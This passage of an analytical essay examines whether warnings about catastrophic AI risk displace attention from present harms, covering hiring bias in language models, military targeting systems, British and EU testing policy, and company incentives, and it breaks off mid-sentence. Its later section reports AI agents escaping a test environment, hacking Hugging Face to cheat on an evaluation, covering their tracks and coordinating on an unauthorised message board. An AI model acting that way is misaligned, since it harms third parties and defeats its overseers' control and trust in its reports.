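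The July card is a clear improvement, and Grok 4.5 works mainly with text, so the lack of an image test is less surprising than it would be for the image tool. The June framework is harder to defend, because its four main risks come from a code of practice under the EU AI Act and the one it added after the scandal was manipulation. This supports a narrower version of the diversion claim, that rules about catastrophe determine which risks a company writes down and so what it has to answer for. It doesn't show that anyone at xAI would have tested the image tool without those rules.

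### Language models that score job applicants

Job applicants usually cannot find out why they were rejected. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday in 2023, and in May 2025 a federal judge in California let him pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the decisions. It had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. A biased program used at that scale could affect a very large number of people, but the scale is not evidence that Workday's software was biased.

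Researchers can test language models for such bias by changing only an applicant's apparent race or sex. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. If an employer interviewed everyone above a certain score, these biases would change an applicant's chance of an interview by about one to three percentage points.

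If a model passed 30% of white men and 28% of equally qualified Black men, the ordinary check for discrimination would miss the gap, because the ratio of 0.93 is well above the four-fifths guideline. An employer would need records of about 8,000 applicants from each group to have a good chance of telling this difference from luck. But if 100,000 Black men applied to companies using the model, about 2,000 of them would lose an interview because of the gap. A developer can generate thousands of résumés in a day, so it can find the bias much more easily than most of its customers can.

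The result depends heavily on how the test works. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added realistic details to a hiring test, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be very selective. The models then favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, even when the researchers told them not to discriminate. So a developer could run one sensible test, conclude that its model slightly disadvantages Black men, and correct for it in a way that increases the model's bias under realistic conditions. Measuring this kind of harm is feasible, but it isn't as simple as the argument for testing present harms first can make it seem.

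Karvonen and Marks, who does safety research at Anthropic, used a technique that safety researchers developed for studying what goes on inside a model. They found the patterns that represent race and sex and neutralised them, which usually reduced the gap to less than one percentage point.

Developers had done some testing of their own. In October 2024, OpenAI published a study of whether ChatGPT answers users differently depending on their names. In hiring, however, the user is the employer, so the study didn't cover fairness to job applicants. Anthropic came closer to that in December 2023, when it tested its model at the time, Claude 2, on 70 kinds of decision, such as who should get a loan or a home. The model favoured women and people who weren't white in some settings, and disfavoured people over 60.

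Anthropic therefore had a suitable test almost three years before its September 2026 system card, whose pages on social bias cover only a question-answering benchmark. Displacement is hardest to rule out in this case because the company greatly expanded its biology tests over the same period. But there are other explanations, and Anthropic has published nothing that shows which is correct. For example, a developer may think that checking a hiring tool is the employer's job, much as Workday does, while the employer assumes that the developer has done it.

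Leaving the decision to a person offers little protection against a biased AI. In 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose between job applicants, with or without advice from a simulated AI. Participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the AI strongly favoured one group, they followed its recommendations about 90% of the time.

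### Military targeting

The most serious complaint about misplaced attention comes from Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), who argue in *Mind the Gap* that the debate about AI and national security has focused on CBRN weapons, which they call hypothetical, and neglected the systems that armies already use for surveillance and targeting.

They argue that fear of CBRN weapons led policymakers to favour two kinds of control, based on how much computing power a developer uses to train a model and on whether it publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that make the model work. President Biden's 2023 order, for example, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Neither control, they say, protects personal data. Developers train commercial models on enormous amounts of it, and an attacker can sometimes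 extract it just by asking a model the right questions, without having the weights. Armed forces are adapting these models for their own use, so information that somebody once gave to an app or posted online could help put that person on a target list.

Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that developers may need to keep personal data out of the training of commercial models, and that armed forces may need to keep those models out of military systems. Their objection to thresholds based on computing power has held up reasonably well, since such thresholds don't distinguish a model that helps doctors from one that helps select targets. Their claim that the danger from CBRN weapons is only hypothetical is less convincing, given newer evidence that models can help trained people with biology.

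Khlaaf and colleagues cite cases from Gaza, where Israel used systems called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. These are not commercial language models, as the researchers acknowledge, but they set a precedent. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found the system right about 90% of the time, and then approved it for wide use. At that rate, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

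If the officers are right, the army tested Lavender, got an alarming result and judged it acceptable. More testing for present harms would not have saved anyone unless somebody also had the power to stop the army from using the system.

Khlaaf and colleagues say the focus on CBRN weapons "occluded a much-needed conversation" about surveillance and targeting. They don't measure this effect, for example by comparing hearings, laws or testing budgets before and after CBRN weapons became prominent. They also leave open whether policymakers ignored targeting on purpose or didn't think of it. Governments' reluctance to restrict their own armed forces could also explain the neglect. The EU AI Act, for instance, exempts military systems, and would probably do so even if nobody had worried about AI and pathogens.

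A strike on a school in Iran has since made the subject much harder to ignore. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the town of Minab, killing at least 123 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths in total and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

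The US military was using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps analysts find and select targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. Citing officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, it also reported that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Other outlets simplified this in their headlines. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists the other causes only in the article, and the headline of a French account, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, also attributes the strike to AI.

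Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The company could be right even if Bloomberg's account is accurate, because a system that receives an old record of a military site may recommend that site without malfunctioning. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether Maven singled out the school or only passed on an old mistake, or how carefully anyone checked the recommendation. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the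 strike.

Requiring a human decision gives less protection when there are very many decisions. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If a proper check of one target takes an analyst two hours, checking 1,000 would take 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour shifts. If 1% of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong and nobody caught them, ten strikes would hit the wrong place.

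An army, at least, could test for this kind of error. Testers could give the system old records of buildings that have since become schools or clinics, mixed with records of real military sites, and count how many of the schools and clinics it recommends as targets. They could then compare how many of these mistakes human reviewers catch when they have two hours per target and when they have two minutes. Nobody outside the Pentagon and its contractors knows whether they ran anything like this on Maven. A developer's test of the underlying language model would not be enough, because much of the danger comes from the age of the data and the speed of the work.

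Nothing reported so far suggests that tests for biological weapons took the place of such a test. Erfan, who publishes a partisan newsletter, writes that the Pentagon had "gutted" the office responsible for protecting civilians. If so, those cuts did more to remove the checks than anything a developer's biology team did.

The longer record is also bad, though harder to interpret. In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI in Somalia. He found that harm to civilians rose after AI was introduced, and found no evidence for the claim that AI had reduced this harm. But President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, around the time the Pentagon set up Project Maven. More strikes under looser rules would probably have killed more civilians with or without AI.

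### Why nobody ran the tests

Reports like these can prove that people were hurt and that no adequate test protected them. It is harder to establish why adequate testing was missing, because most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the explanation. OpenAI wrote its own account, and a company would rather admit that it overlooked a problem than that it pursued users' approval. The Washington Post relied partly on anonymous former staff, who may be angry with xAI or want to distance themselves from what it did. Bloomberg's sources had seen a review that nobody else can read.

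The safety researchers' reading also fits xAI better than it fits OpenAI, which had extensive tests for severe risks but no release test for flattery. This is the imbalance critics complain about, even if the testing for severe risks didn't cause the lack of a flattery test.

Lawsuits might eventually provide better evidence, because a court can make a company hand over the emails and test plans that would show why it left out a test.

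## How official test programmes in Britain and the European Union were narrowed

Governments usually give reasons for changing an official test programme, while companies rarely explain why they left out a test. In 2025 the British government took bias off the agenda of its AI testing institute, and the drafters of an EU code moved discrimination from a list of compulsory risks to a list of optional ones. Biological weapons and hacking stayed on the institute's agenda and on the code's compulsory list. This is close to what the diversion claim describes, so the reasons for the changes matter a lot.

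### Britain takes bias off the agenda

Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of the Bletchley summit, with a very broad remit. Ministers promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas that early tests would "likely" cover: abilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, the strength of models' safeguards, loss of control, and "societal impacts". The last of these included psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, effects on democracy and systemic discrimination. The government expected to do some of this work after a model's release, using data on how people used it and reports of incidents.

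On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute. The government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. In the same announcement, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

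Those two statements are compatible only if the institute had done little work on bias, and Kyle went on to argue roughly that. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute since its launch, also said that it had focused on security from the start. Kyle (2025) added in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the change matched what the public expected of such an organisation, but he cited no survey.

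Kyle was wrong about the institute's original plan but may have been right about the work it was doing. If nobody there was measuring bias by February 2025, the government dropped a plan to do so without stopping any existing tests. That would still be a loss for anyone who had relied on the 2023 promise, but a different one from moving ten fairness testers to biology.

Kyle's other reason was that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. He gave two examples, the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. The challenge, a grant competition for ways to reduce bias, opened in October 2023 with up to £400,000, about what the institute now spends in two days. Neither programme lets official testers measure a new model's bias before its release. The challenge already existed when Sunak's government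 included bias in the institute's plan, so ministers then apparently didn't think the challenge made the institute's work on bias unnecessary.

This reason became weaker in July 2026, when the government broke up Kyle's former department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists where responsibility for AI strategy, online safety and the office for equality moved, but does not mention bias in AI. The grants and the assurance work may well have continued somewhere, but the minister in charge of the institute no longer runs a department that also handles bias.

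The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported two objections on the day of the renaming. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, feared the government would not address a whole range of harms it had promised to tackle, and said it was unclear whether any plan to do so remained. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that more such scandals could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He thought it risked leaving decisions about training data to the most powerful internet platforms.

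Birtwistle was right to ask for a plan, and Kyle's two examples hardly amount to one. The scandals are weaker evidence that the institute should have carried it out. In the Dutch case, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a program that scored applicants for risk. The institute tests the most advanced general models, so it probably wouldn't have examined that program under either name.

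Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected for a different reason. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) welcomed signs that the institute might investigate the risks of using advanced AI in defence, but worried that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would help unready systems get approval. She wanted evaluations insulated from partnerships with industry. The government had announced the renaming together with a new agreement with Anthropic, though another unit ran that agreement, which was about using AI in public services.

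### What the institute studies in 2026

Some of the 2023 plan for societal impacts has survived. The AI Security Institute features its hacking tests alongside a large study, published in *Science*, of how chatbots persuade people. In September 2025, seven months after it was renamed, the institute published a study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters.

The institute has also studied emotional reliance on AI. Tech World BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* (2025) describes its survey of more than 2,000 British adults. A third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and about one in 25 did so every day. The institute also examined an online community of more than two million Reddit users interested in AI companions. A survey can help testers decide which conversations to try, though it can't show whether a particular model harms lonely people.

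Psychological effects, manipulation and democracy, three of the six topics under "societal impacts", still get some attention. All three are about what a model does to the person talking to it. The government explicitly dropped the topic that most concerns people who never talk to the model, such as a job applicant whose résumé it scores.

The security tests, in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology, are more extensive. In one recent comparison, the institute found that the best models with downloadable weights were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap matters because a developer can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

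Even this work depends on the companies' cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider the institute highly effective but point out that it has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the two companies might not let the institute test new models. Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. Restoring bias to the institute's remit would therefore not guarantee that anyone could test for it before release.

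### The EU's compulsory and optional risks

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are large-scale risks specific to such models. The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do this, so the European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write a code of practice, with comments from about 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can more easily show that it complies with the law.

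Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, divided the risks into two lists in March 2025.

| List | Risks |
|---|---|
| Every signatory assesses them | CBRN attacks, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| The signatory assesses them only under certain conditions | Discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, sexual images of children, intimate images made without consent, the environment, democratic processes, financial stability, major accidents, critical infrastructure |

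Assessing the risk of discrimination had been compulsory until then, according to *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025). Caroli had helped write the AI Act as a European Parliament staffer, and the other two were taking part in the consultation on the code.

The table's two lists do not exactly separate present harms from catastrophes. The second list includes major accidents and attacks on critical infrastructure, which could kill many people. Harmful manipulation is on the first list, and the drafters defined it to include large-scale fraud, which is already common, and the exploitation of people because of characteristics such as race or age.

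Critics called the second list optional, which is slightly too strong. A signatory had to add a risk from it if the model could reasonably be foreseen to pose that risk and the risk was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". But the company would judge for itself whether a risk met both conditions, and it would save money by deciding that it did not.

For each compulsory risk, a company had to define levels of danger, including one it would treat as unacceptable. It didn't have to do this for discrimination, which wasn't on the compulsory list, so no amount of bias would automatically count as too much. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group whose European office employs Lazaro Cabrera, published *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* in 2025. The paper adds that outside assessors would only have to examine the risks the company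 had selected. An assessor who thought the company had wrongly left out discrimination would have no duty to say so.

### The argument about high-impact capabilities

The drafters based the split on the Act's three-part definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to such things as health, safety or fundamental rights. And it must be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the models.

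On the drafters' reading, discrimination usually fails the first part. A fairly weak model can mark down women's résumés, and much simpler software did so before language models existed. Older models can't, however, give much help to an expert who wants to create a new pathogen. The drafters reasoned that if the same harm would occur with a less capable model, advanced capabilities didn't produce it, however serious it is. They emphasised that they considered some of the removed risks serious, but thought other laws dealt with them better.

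Several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act disagreed, including Brando Benifei, who had led the work for the European Parliament. They wrote to the Commission later in March that these assessments were never meant to be voluntary. In their view, high-impact capabilities help determine which models the rules cover, but once a model is covered, its provider must assess every large-scale risk the model poses, including risks to fundamental rights. The Act's introductory text supports them by listing harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk.

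The drafters' reading is closer to the wording of the definition, which requires the *risk* to be specific to those capabilities. In EU law the introductory text helps with interpretation but can't override the articles. Still, it would be odd for legislators to put fundamental rights in the definition if hardly any threat to them could qualify.

Much depends on what "specific to" means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employers use a weak model to screen 100,000 women, and its bias makes 1% of them, or 1,000, lose an interview. A much better model has the same bias, but employers use it to screen 10 million women because it reads résumés so well, and 100,000 lose an interview. The bias isn't specific to advanced capabilities, but the additional 99,000 lost interviews might be, since employers wouldn't have used the weaker model so widely. A strict reading would exclude them all because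 the weaker model has the same bias.

The same strict reading, that a risk must be absent from weaker models, would also exclude hacking, which is on the compulsory list. Criminals and spies have already used models well below the most advanced ones to carry out damaging cyberattacks. If a risk only has to be larger in the most advanced models, hacking qualifies, and some kinds of discrimination might too.

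CDT cites research which found that larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones did, but could also be more prejudiced against people who use it. This is a good counterexample to the claim that bias is unrelated to capability, but it doesn't show that most discrimination gets worse as models improve.

The drafters were only partly right that other laws cover these risks. They named the rest of the AI Act, the EU's data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. CDT reviewed all four and found gaps in each. The Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many AI developers don't run a service of that kind.

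A more important gap is in the AI Act itself. Its rules against bias apply mainly to systems, such as a finished hiring tool, rather than the underlying models. A small company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model might have to check it for discrimination without knowing what was in the training data or being able to retrain the model. CDT also points out that the draft code required the model's developer to share only limited information about that data. In principle, it makes sense to give the duty to the company closest to the job applicant, because bias depends on how an employer uses the tool, but the duty isn't much use if that company can't fix the bias it finds.

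*Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter to the Commission signed by children's rights, free speech and digital rights groups, made a similar case. The groups objected especially that the drafters had downgraded sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent. The Grok scandal nine months later supported their objection, because the Digital Services Act covered X but had not prevented the scandal.

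### The final code and the first months of enforcement

The Commission published the final code in July 2025 and kept the same four risks as compulsory. Signatories must also work through other possible risks, including those to fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic. This is more demanding than only having companies look at a list, but it still leaves the decision to them.

Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported that Benifei considered the provisions on fundamental rights an important gain. But Benifei and other members of the European Parliament also complained that the Commission had let public transparency measures be removed at the last minute and rules on risk assessment be weakened. Axel Voss, one of these members, said the group still thought the code narrowed the Act's scope.

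In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters still called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition of systemic risk. They wanted the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to those capabilities. They had also written the chapter assuming that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

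The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. By early December it was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped from their test environments. The case concerns cyber offence and loss of control, which are both compulsory under the code. But any regulator would probably have started with a case like this, whatever the code required, so it is weak evidence of whether the Commission would pursue a company for failing to test for discrimination.

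Outsiders can't easily count how many companies chose to assess discrimination under the code, because companies send the full explanation of which risks they selected to the Commission's AI Office. The companies' own safety frameworks provide a hint. Even after the Grok scandal, the main risks in xAI's framework were the four compulsory ones, as critics of the draft had predicted.

### Three explanations

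People who believe the diversion claim could see both changes as proof that fear of catastrophe displaced concern about bias, but at least two other explanations are plausible. Each explanation should have left different evidence in the documents.

| Explanation | What the documents should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Advocates of work on catastrophic risks had bias removed | The most catastrophic risks gain ground, ordinary crimes gain nothing, and safety groups support the change |
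| Politics had become hostile to work on bias | Bias goes while politically safe present harms stay, at a time when governments are backing away from the subject |
| Other laws or bodies already covered bias | Officials name the replacement, it has the necessary powers, and other risks with their own laws go too |

The influence of catastrophic-risk advocates does not fit the British dates well as an explanation. These advocates had unusual influence on the government in November 2023, when it organised a summit largely about extreme risks, yet its plan for the institute at that time included bias. In 2025 the government removed bias but gave more attention to fraud and child sexual abuse, which do not threaten civilisation. The announcement of the institute's new name mentioned chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control, the risk that worries many safety researchers most. Kyle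 mentioned loss of control only in his statement and letter ten days later, after he had discussed crime and national security.

The explanation fits the EU somewhat better. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, chaired one of the groups that wrote the code. The drafters also gave signatories a list of features to consider when choosing further risks, including whether the harm happens quickly, is very hard to reverse, and can be caused by a small number of people. These features fit an engineered pandemic very well but fit discrimination badly, since it usually builds up through thousands of separate decisions.

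But Bengio's group worked on technical safeguards, and the international report on AI safety that he led treats bias and privacy as established harms of general-purpose AI. Anka Reuel, who led the audit of developers' social impact reporting, was also a drafter. The Future Society and Pour Demain, two policy groups that also work on severe risks from advanced AI, signed the civil society letter demanding that the drafters put discrimination back on the compulsory list. They would have been unlikely to sign it if safety advocates had wanted discrimination removed.

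Political hostility to work on bias is the explanation that best fits the British documents. The government removed bias from the institute's work, but not present harms in general, since it created a new team to work on some of them. It also paired bias with freedom of speech, and that wording makes more sense as an answer to people who think AI safety is a cover for censorship than as a description of the institute's work. In the same week, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. American companies were also finding bias an awkward subject, according to a model designer at one of them who spoke to Reuel and colleagues.

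This evidence is circumstantial. The government said it had refused to sign the declaration in Paris because the text lacked practical clarity and didn't address harder questions about security. Nobody has published a document in which a minister or an American official asked for bias to be dropped. A government that simply wanted a clearer security agency could have made almost the same announcement, though it would have had less reason to mention freedom of speech.

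In the EU, hostility to work on bias explains much less of the narrowing. The drafters downgraded sexual images of children at the same time as discrimination, and no political movement objects to tests for such images. They also downgraded financial stability and major accidents. A general wish for lighter regulation fits this pattern better. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that somebody at a workshop on the code argued for demanding less of companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation.

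The EU code's drafters openly gave division of labour with other laws as a reason and named those laws, as this explanation predicts. But it doesn't explain the whole list. Harmful manipulation remained compulsory although another part of the AI Act already bans some manipulative uses of AI, and the drafters cited the guidelines on that ban when they defined the risk. If overlap with other law had been decisive, manipulation should have been one of the first risks removed. The drafters' reading of "high-impact capabilities" seems to have mattered more, with the other laws making that reading easier to accept.

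In Britain, Kyle named a grant competition and some work on assurance. He could have made a much better case by citing the bodies that enforce equality and data protection law, which have powers over companies that discriminate. Perhaps he thought this was too obvious to mention. But if the division of labour had been planned, we'd expect these bodies to have taken on new work when the institute gave up its work on bias, and nothing in his statement or letter suggests that any did.

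A fourth explanation is that the EU's drafters wanted a code that companies would sign. According to the civil society letter, the drafters had defended their draft by saying that it made compliance as easy as possible, because it followed a type of safety framework that many companies already used. The letter's signatories replied that all but one of the frameworks cited failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and sexual images of children. The Ada Lovelace Institute also thought the draft largely followed existing practice, although it considered the code significant progress overall.

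Concern about catastrophe could still have mattered indirectly. Safety researchers helped develop the idea of testing for dangerous capabilities, companies built their frameworks around it, and the EU's drafters then used those frameworks as a model. This could have narrowed the EU's test programme without anyone opposing tests for discrimination, because by 2025 companies had ready-made thresholds for biological weapons and none for bias.

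## Evidence on whether catastrophe warnings serve AI companies

AI companies benefit from describing a danger early when their own safety frameworks become a model for official rules, as happened with the EU code. The claim that catastrophe warnings serve these companies' interests covers this benefit and several quite different ones.

Critics argued forcefully in September and October 2026 that catastrophe warnings serve AI companies. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could soon wipe out humanity. Gebru told WIRED that all the doom talk was "meant to distract us". More critics made the same argument after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on 12 September urging developers to slow down together.

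They were making at least three different claims.

| Version of the interest claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings advertise the product's power | Buyers respond better to an alarming launch than to an equally impressive quiet one | The alarm puts buyers and investors off |
| Warnings shift blame from the maker to the machine | Companies plead the system's autonomy when somebody sues | Companies admit their own mistakes and pay for the damage |
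| Warnings steer lawmakers towards voluntary tests and away from liability | The companies that warn most also fight binding laws hardest | The companies that warn most support laws that bind them |

### Fear as advertising

Bender told the BBC in May that the companies' warnings work as advertising, calling them "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). The idea is that customers will assume software capable of threatening humanity can also do their accounts. Gebru has a similar complaint about the word "superintelligent". Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that on 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

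In 2023, many warnings of catastrophe could fairly be called "unsubstantiated", but the ones about hacking no longer can. The jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was real, though sceptics suspected a sales pitch when Anthropic restricted the model. Warnings of extinction are still unsubstantiated. A warning can be accurate and still help sell a product, so its accuracy doesn't settle whether it is an advertisement.

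The effect of a warning on sales is hard to separate from the effect of the model itself. An announcement that a model is dangerously good at hacking usually comes with test results showing that it is also good at programming, and customers may care only about the programming. If one company's orders rose by 30% after an alarming launch, and a rival's rose by 25% after the quiet launch of an equally good model, the warning would account for at most about 5 percentage points, assuming the companies were otherwise alike. None of the critics discussed here offers such a comparison.

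Investors' behaviour is slight evidence against the claim that the warnings work as advertising. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell in the days when Amodei, Altman and Musk were all urging a slowdown. But Anthropic's shares were not yet publicly traded, so the fall is weak evidence of what its investors thought. They could have been pleased that the warnings implied a powerful product, while shareholders in chip makers worried about lower sales.

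Two further financial benefits have less to do with attracting customers. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they are spending investors' money so fast. If all developers slowed down, each could spend less on training without falling behind. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, asks whether the story of a godlike AI that will save or destroy humanity is a way to seize natural resources and consolidate power. Gebru thinks the data centres that use those resources aren't really necessary.

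The spending argument shows that the companies had something to gain, but Amodei was interested in cooperation long before Anthropic had these expenses. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety as more of them joined the field. The promise of a superintelligence that cures diseases is surely a better argument for building data centres than the threat of one that kills everybody, and the warnings might even strengthen local opposition.

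### Blame for the maker or the machine

Gebru's best argument compares AI models to bridges. In a WIRED interview that Moskovitz (2026) quoted on the social network Mastodon, Gebru objects to companies saying that their models "went rogue" and asks, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" When a bridge falls down, she says, people ask "who is the person who built this bridge to be so flimsy?" and nobody investigates whether the bridge was ethical or sentient.

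In *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, the computer scientist Ringer (2026) makes the same accusation, that companies "launder responsibility" through their tools. Ringer argues that companies want people to believe AI may set out to disempower humanity of its own volition, when the companies themselves are deliberately disempowering other people. Ringer's first example is mathematics, where twenty-seven winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's most prestigious prize, signed a declaration criticising how AI companies behave towards the field. Ringer complains that the companies treat famous open problems as benchmarks and rush out results in a way that sidelines mathematicians.

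In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) thinks Altman and Amodei talk as if they were "passive witnesses to an inevitable danger" that somebody else should prevent. He considers this misdirection.

The Hugging Face hack is a good test of the comparison. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that OpenAI was evaluating the agents with reduced safeguards when they got onto the open internet. They attacked Hugging Face to try to cheat on the evaluation and cover their tracks. The outside research groups METR and Redwood Research found that around 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and around 700 had taken part in the attack. People at OpenAI chose the task, reduced the safeguards and built the environment that failed to hold the agents, although it is natural to describe the incident only in terms of what the agents did.

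OpenAI's published account was mostly about the agents' behaviour, such as persisting at tasks that seemed impossible and adopting each other's goals. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Anthropic was plainer about its own part when it disclosed three intrusions it had previously missed. It said the test environments were not sealed "due to a misunderstanding", which is a human error. So the companies' accounts give only mixed support to the blame-shifting version of the argument.

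Gebru's comparison is wrong if it implies that studying the machine excuses its maker. After the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940, engineers spent years working out how the wind had made it twist, and as a result designers now test long bridges in wind tunnels. Explaining how agents came to attack a company is useful for the same reason, and OpenAI can still be made to pay.

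Gebru also mentions the permits a bridge builder needs. Engineers must satisfy someone else that a bridge will hold before the public drives over it, and they do so by considering loads it may never carry. This is a good argument for compulsory testing before release, including for dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, but a much weaker one for waiting until there are victims.

A company's warnings could easily hurt it in court. American judges sometimes decide negligence by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the damage it might prevent, multiplied by the probability of that damage. If sealing a test environment properly costs $1 million and an escape would do $50 million of damage, a 1% chance of escape makes the expected damage $500,000, and a company might defend its decision not to pay. At a 10% chance, the expected damage is $5 million and the same decision looks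 negligent. An executive who has told newspapers that agents are likely to escape has helped the plaintiff establish the higher figure.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action over the Hugging Face hack in which the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy doesn't excuse OpenAI. Since January 2026, California law has also barred anyone who develops or uses an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Slabe proposes going further by creating a new criminal offence for companies whose agents cause preventable harm.

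In the prospectus for its share offering, which Duball also discusses, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and noted that it is unclear which laws apply. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions, so this is weak evidence of what Anthropic expects. Still, its lawyers evidently don't think that calling the agents autonomous would protect the company from lawsuits.

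Blame-shifting might work better on the public than on judges. Researchers could give people one of two accounts of the same hack, describing either what the agents did or what OpenAI's staff did, and ask who should pay for the damage.

### The standards signed at the White House

The third version of the claim is about the law. Gebru told Democracy Now! on 1 October that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that an industry is getting the rules it wants from the people who are supposed to control it. Two days earlier, Trump had signed a voluntary accord with Elon Musk, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

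The accord is two pages long. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

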